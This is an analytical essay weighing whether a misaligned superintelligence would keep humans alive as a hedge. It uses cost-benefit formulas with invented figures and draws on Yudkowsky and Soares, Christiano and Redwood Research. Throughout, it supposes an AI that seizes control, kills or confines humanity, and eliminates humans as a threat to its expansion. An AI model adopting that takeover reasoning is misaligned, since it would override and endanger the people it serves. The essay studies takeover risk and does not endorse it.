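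Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would have a better substitute for humans in almost every role. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider the suggestion that an AI would value a human point of view. They reply that even if it wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many kinds of AI minds, which could differ from one another far more than people do and use much less energy.

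An imperfect substitute can still be disastrous for whatever it replaces. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the same supplement, notes that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, although horses were still useful for some farm work and for sport. Most of the remaining horses were kept because people liked them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people still keep cattle partly because they do not yet know how to turn the same materials into something more useful.

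The best reply is the example of bees. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes their pollination as "not trivial to replace". V − S is large for bees because people are poor at building small flying machines, but a superintelligence would have far fewer limits of that kind. Research that revealed a use for humans would also tend to show how that use worked, which is most of what the AI would need to design a replacement.

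Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from current AI systems. They say that a human and an AI together play chess better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI to make a diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone.

Experiments mostly support them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone. Teams did better when the partners divided the work, though this finding is exploratory and the results varied widely between experiments.

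Which partner is stronger matters most for a superintelligence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an earlier analysis of 106 experiments in which teams gained 0.46 standard deviations over the better partner when the human was stronger, and lost 0.54 when the AI was. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, found the same loss in all six clinical settings they examined, where clinicians with AI help beat unaided clinicians but not the AI. A coding benchmark designed for collaboration showed the opposite. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists working with an AI to find brief arousals in sleep recordings usually did not beat it at spotting individual arousals, but they often did better on the total counts that matter to doctors, and people coped better with unusual cases.

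Some of these losses would not carry over to a superintelligence. In radiology, the doctors were less accurate than the AI but had the final say, and the team did badly because they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A superintelligence would have the final say and could ignore bad advice, so human advice would at worst waste its time. The experiments are good evidence against keeping people in charge of tasks that an AI does better, but weaker evidence that people know nothing an AI could use. The results on unusual cases suggest that people sometimes know things that present systems could use.

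For other proposed uses, a designed mind would not help. An AI that wanted to study human consciousness would need humans, or very close copies of them. An AI that wanted to prove to aliens that it had spared its makers would need to have spared them, unless it could fake the evidence. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* concedes that if distant observers could not easily check, killing humans and fabricating the proof might take fewer resources than sparing them. Where neither fakes nor designed minds would work, S is close to zero and the value of the hedge depends on R.

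### Bringing people back

R depends on what the AI saved before it destroyed humanity. New humans grown from stored genomes would have no language or customs except those the AI taught them. They might be enough for research on human biology, and perhaps on consciousness.

Written records would restore some of the culture but not the people. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. An AI that relied on humanity's books and videos would have the same problem on a larger scale.

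A brain scan would preserve much more, but current scans leave out a great deal. To map every connection in a brain, researchers cut the dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. The images show little about which chemical signals each connection uses, or about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, nobody can yet work out how a brain functions from its structure alone, or say which details a faithful copy would need. Nobody has recorded every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain, either.

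The most advanced brain simulations are still far from reproducing a human brain. In March 2026, Eon Systems ran a copy of a fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, in a simulated body. The simulated fly walked and groomed itself but could not form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or would be useful.

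A superintelligence could probably overcome many of these obstacles, so present failures are weak evidence of what R would be for a mature AI. They matter more for an AI that acted early, because it would have to rely on the records that existed then.

A superintelligence might not need the original human society, even if that society is too complex to summarise, as *AI Needs Us?* claims. It could recreate people and observe them, as long as it wanted to know how such societies behave and not what this particular one would have done next.

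The strongest objection to relying on records is that nobody can be sure what to record for a use not yet imagined. A scan that left out some chemical detail of the brain might be useless if that detail turned out to matter. For such uses, R could be unlimited, however good the scan looked when the AI made it.

Even so, an AI that took the hedge argument seriously would have a strong reason to make records. Suppose a use has no substitute, so that V − S is 1,000. Without records the hedge is worth 10, and with scans that reduce R to 50 it is worth 0.5. The scans would therefore be worth 9.5 to an AI about to destroy humanity, and it should make them if they cost less. The argument supports keeping a good archive much more strongly than it supports keeping anyone alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might preserve human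 brains "in amber" or store a digital record of how their atoms were arranged, but they do not regard either as a happy ending.

### A few thousand people

An AI that distrusted records could keep living people, but it would hardly need eight billion of them. The critical reply to the 2023 letter, which proposed keeping a few thousand, adds that a collection of living brains would be enough for some research.

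This is a special case of the argument about substitutes, because the best substitute for most people alive today is other people. Once the AI has a sample of people, S for everyone else is whatever that sample can provide, and V − S is only what the remaining billions would add, as with the marginal species in a search for drugs.

Keeping only a sample of people would make K much smaller. At Turchin's 10 tons of habitat per person, 5,000 people would need only 50,000 tons. A sample would also protect, with the fewest resources, against the possibility that the AI can discover a use only by observing living humans, because 5,000 people are enough for a great many observations.

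A sample would miss some rare traits. If the use depended on a trait found in one person in a thousand, a random group of 5,000 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one person with it. If only one person in a million had the trait, the chance would be 0.5%. An AI could improve on a random choice by testing everyone first, but only for traits it already knew about. It could also keep genetic samples from everyone else.

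If the AI later wanted to observe a larger society, it could let the sample grow. At 2% a year, 5,000 people would become eight billion in about 720 years, which may not be long for an AI that plans to exist for billions of years. Keeping the whole population is worthwhile only if the AI would need a very large society soon, or if it could not regrow something about the present one.

### When the AI has its answer

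The 1974 argument gives a reason to wait only while there is something left to learn. The faster a superintelligence learned, the sooner it would know whether humans had a use, though defenders of the hedge stress how much it would learn as a point in the hedge's favor. If it found no use, the hedge would be worth nothing and the AI would have no further reason to maintain it.

A superintelligence would probably stop keeping humans as a hedge before it was certain that they had no use. Suppose that keeping them takes resources worth 0.001 units a year, that there is a one in 100 chance that they have a use, and that in this use they would be worth 10 units more than the best substitute. If the use exists, each year of research has a 50% chance of revealing it, so each year without a discovery roughly halves the chance that it exists. After six such years, the chance is about one in 6,300,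 and the resources needed to keep humans for another year would be worth more than the expected benefit.

| Chance that a year's research reveals the use, if there is one | How long the AI keeps humans if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 years |
| 5% | 32 years |
| 2% | 35 years |
| 1% or less | It does not start |

With these invented figures, slower learning gives humans more time, but only up to a point. If the AI learned very slowly, it would gain so little from each year's research that even the first year would not be worth the resources. Humans are protected for a long time only if the AI learns slowly and keeping them takes extremely few resources.

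Other civilisations are the best candidate for something a superintelligence would learn about only slowly. Thinking harder would not tell it which ones it will meet in the distant future, so if it might someday want humans for trade or diplomacy with them, it would have a reason to keep humans until it knew.

But a use so far in the future also gives the AI a very long time to perfect its records. One generation of close observation might teach it most of what it could learn from humans about evolved minds. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* says the most plausible way for humans to survive is as a stored record that aliens eventually buy and run as digital copies. The AI would then benefit from the trade without keeping any people alive in the meantime.

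### What keeping humans would cost

The argument is appealing mostly because K looks small. Soares lists several reasons humans would still be in the way. The biosphere contains energy that an AI could burn to develop faster. The sun contains far more, and an AI that enclosed it to capture its light would leave the Earth to freeze unless it made an exception. A faster start would also let the AI reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

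In a comment on Soares's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans. He noted that a trillionth of present human society's resources is about $100 a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, mainly because it would delay the AI's expansion, probably by less than a month. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth.

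These estimates give the hedge argument only limited support, because p and R may be small too. Suppose an AI expects to control a billion stars, and keeping humans would use resources equivalent to one. At Turchin's odds of about one in 1,000 for the more exotic uses, the hedge is worthwhile only if the AI would lose the equivalent of more than 1,000 stars without living humans. Recreating people from good records could hardly take that many resources. The argument therefore needs a use for which records would fail and the best substitute would be worth over 1,000 stars less than living humans.

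K could also be much higher than a billionth. Redwood Research describes an impatient AI that might lose more than a millionth of everything it wants if it were delayed by a month. If several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, one that stopped to protect humans might lose a substantial share to its rivals. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

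Humans might also be dangerous to the AI. Soares points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and thinks it would be easier to take them apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them. Defeat by a rival would be as permanent for the AI as extinction would be for humans, so sparing humans and killing them could both lead to irreversible losses. If the AI would lose 1,000,000 in such a defeat, in the units of the first example, a one in 10 million chance of it would cancel the hedge's value of 0.1.

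The size of the danger depends on how powerful the AI already is. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. At one in a billion, the expected loss in the example is 0.001. Another comment on Soares's post proposed several superintelligent police for every human, and argued that they would take few resources compared with feeding the people they guarded. A young AI would not have the resources for such guards and would be in much more danger from humans.

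Even a worthwhile hedge might not be enough to make an AI act. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never get round to tiny priorities unrelated to what they are already doing, however little effort these would take. It considers this failure possible but unlikely in an AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* bases human survival on goodwill instead. It supposes that AIs might have at least as much goodwill towards humans as people would have towards a civilisation of octopuses that they could spare by giving up very little. An AI with that much goodwill would not need the hedge as a reason to spare humans, though an AI with none would have to expect a net gain from it.

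### When the hedge is strongest

The hedge is worth most to a young AI, which knows little about what humans might be good for, cannot yet build good substitutes for them, and has only poor records from which to recreate them. These limits raise p × min(V − S, R). But a young AI also has the most to fear from humans and the most to gain from speed, so its K is high too.

As the AI matures, both sides of the comparison fall. The table gives one way this might happen, again with invented numbers.

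| Stage | p | V − S | R | Value of the hedge | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still fighting for control | 0.01 | 500 | Unlimited | 5 | 20 |
| Secure, but still learning | 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mature | 0.0001 | 10 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

With these numbers, the hedge would protect humans only in the middle stage, and they would first have to survive the struggle for control. They might survive it for another reason, such as the AI needing people to run its power stations. Other numbers would lengthen or remove the protected period. It would be longest if the AI became safe from humans long before it could scan a brain or design a good replacement for one, and if the remaining questions took a long time but few resources to answer.

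### What kind of survival

A hedge gives the AI a reason to keep humans available, which is much less than a reason to treat them well. While the AI did not know what use it might have for people, it would have some reason to leave them unaltered and to keep different kinds of them, since it might otherwise lose what it later needed. It could do both while keeping people imprisoned or frozen.

Finding a use for humans might make things worse for them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare useful humans to hens. Farmers keep hens because they have no cheaper way to make eggs, but they keep them in crowded and often miserable conditions because that yields the most eggs for the money. Breeders have also produced chickens with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk. The pressure to treat the birds better comes from people who care about chickens,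 not from demand for eggs. An AI that valued humans for a single product would likewise breed or engineer them to supply more of it, and it would probably not choose to copy the people alive today.

Humans could also survive in ways that few people would choose. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might house them in a shelter and boil the oceans. *Living with AGI how to avoid extinction* describes a future in which humans survive only as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance", and raises the question of what sort of existence that would be.

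Some of the proposed uses would require treating humans better. Ambassadors and critics might need education and some freedom, and an AI that wanted to observe a normal human society would have to leave one largely alone. But these arrangements would take more resources than a cell, which raises K.

One reader of the 2023 letter worried that such appeals might replace a risk of extinction with a risk of lives not worth living. The formula partly supports this worry. Anything that lowers K makes the hedge easier to justify, and an AI could lower K by keeping fewer people, giving them less room and guarding them more closely. The hedge argument is therefore most likely to succeed for the forms of survival with the lowest K, which may be among the worst for the people who survive.
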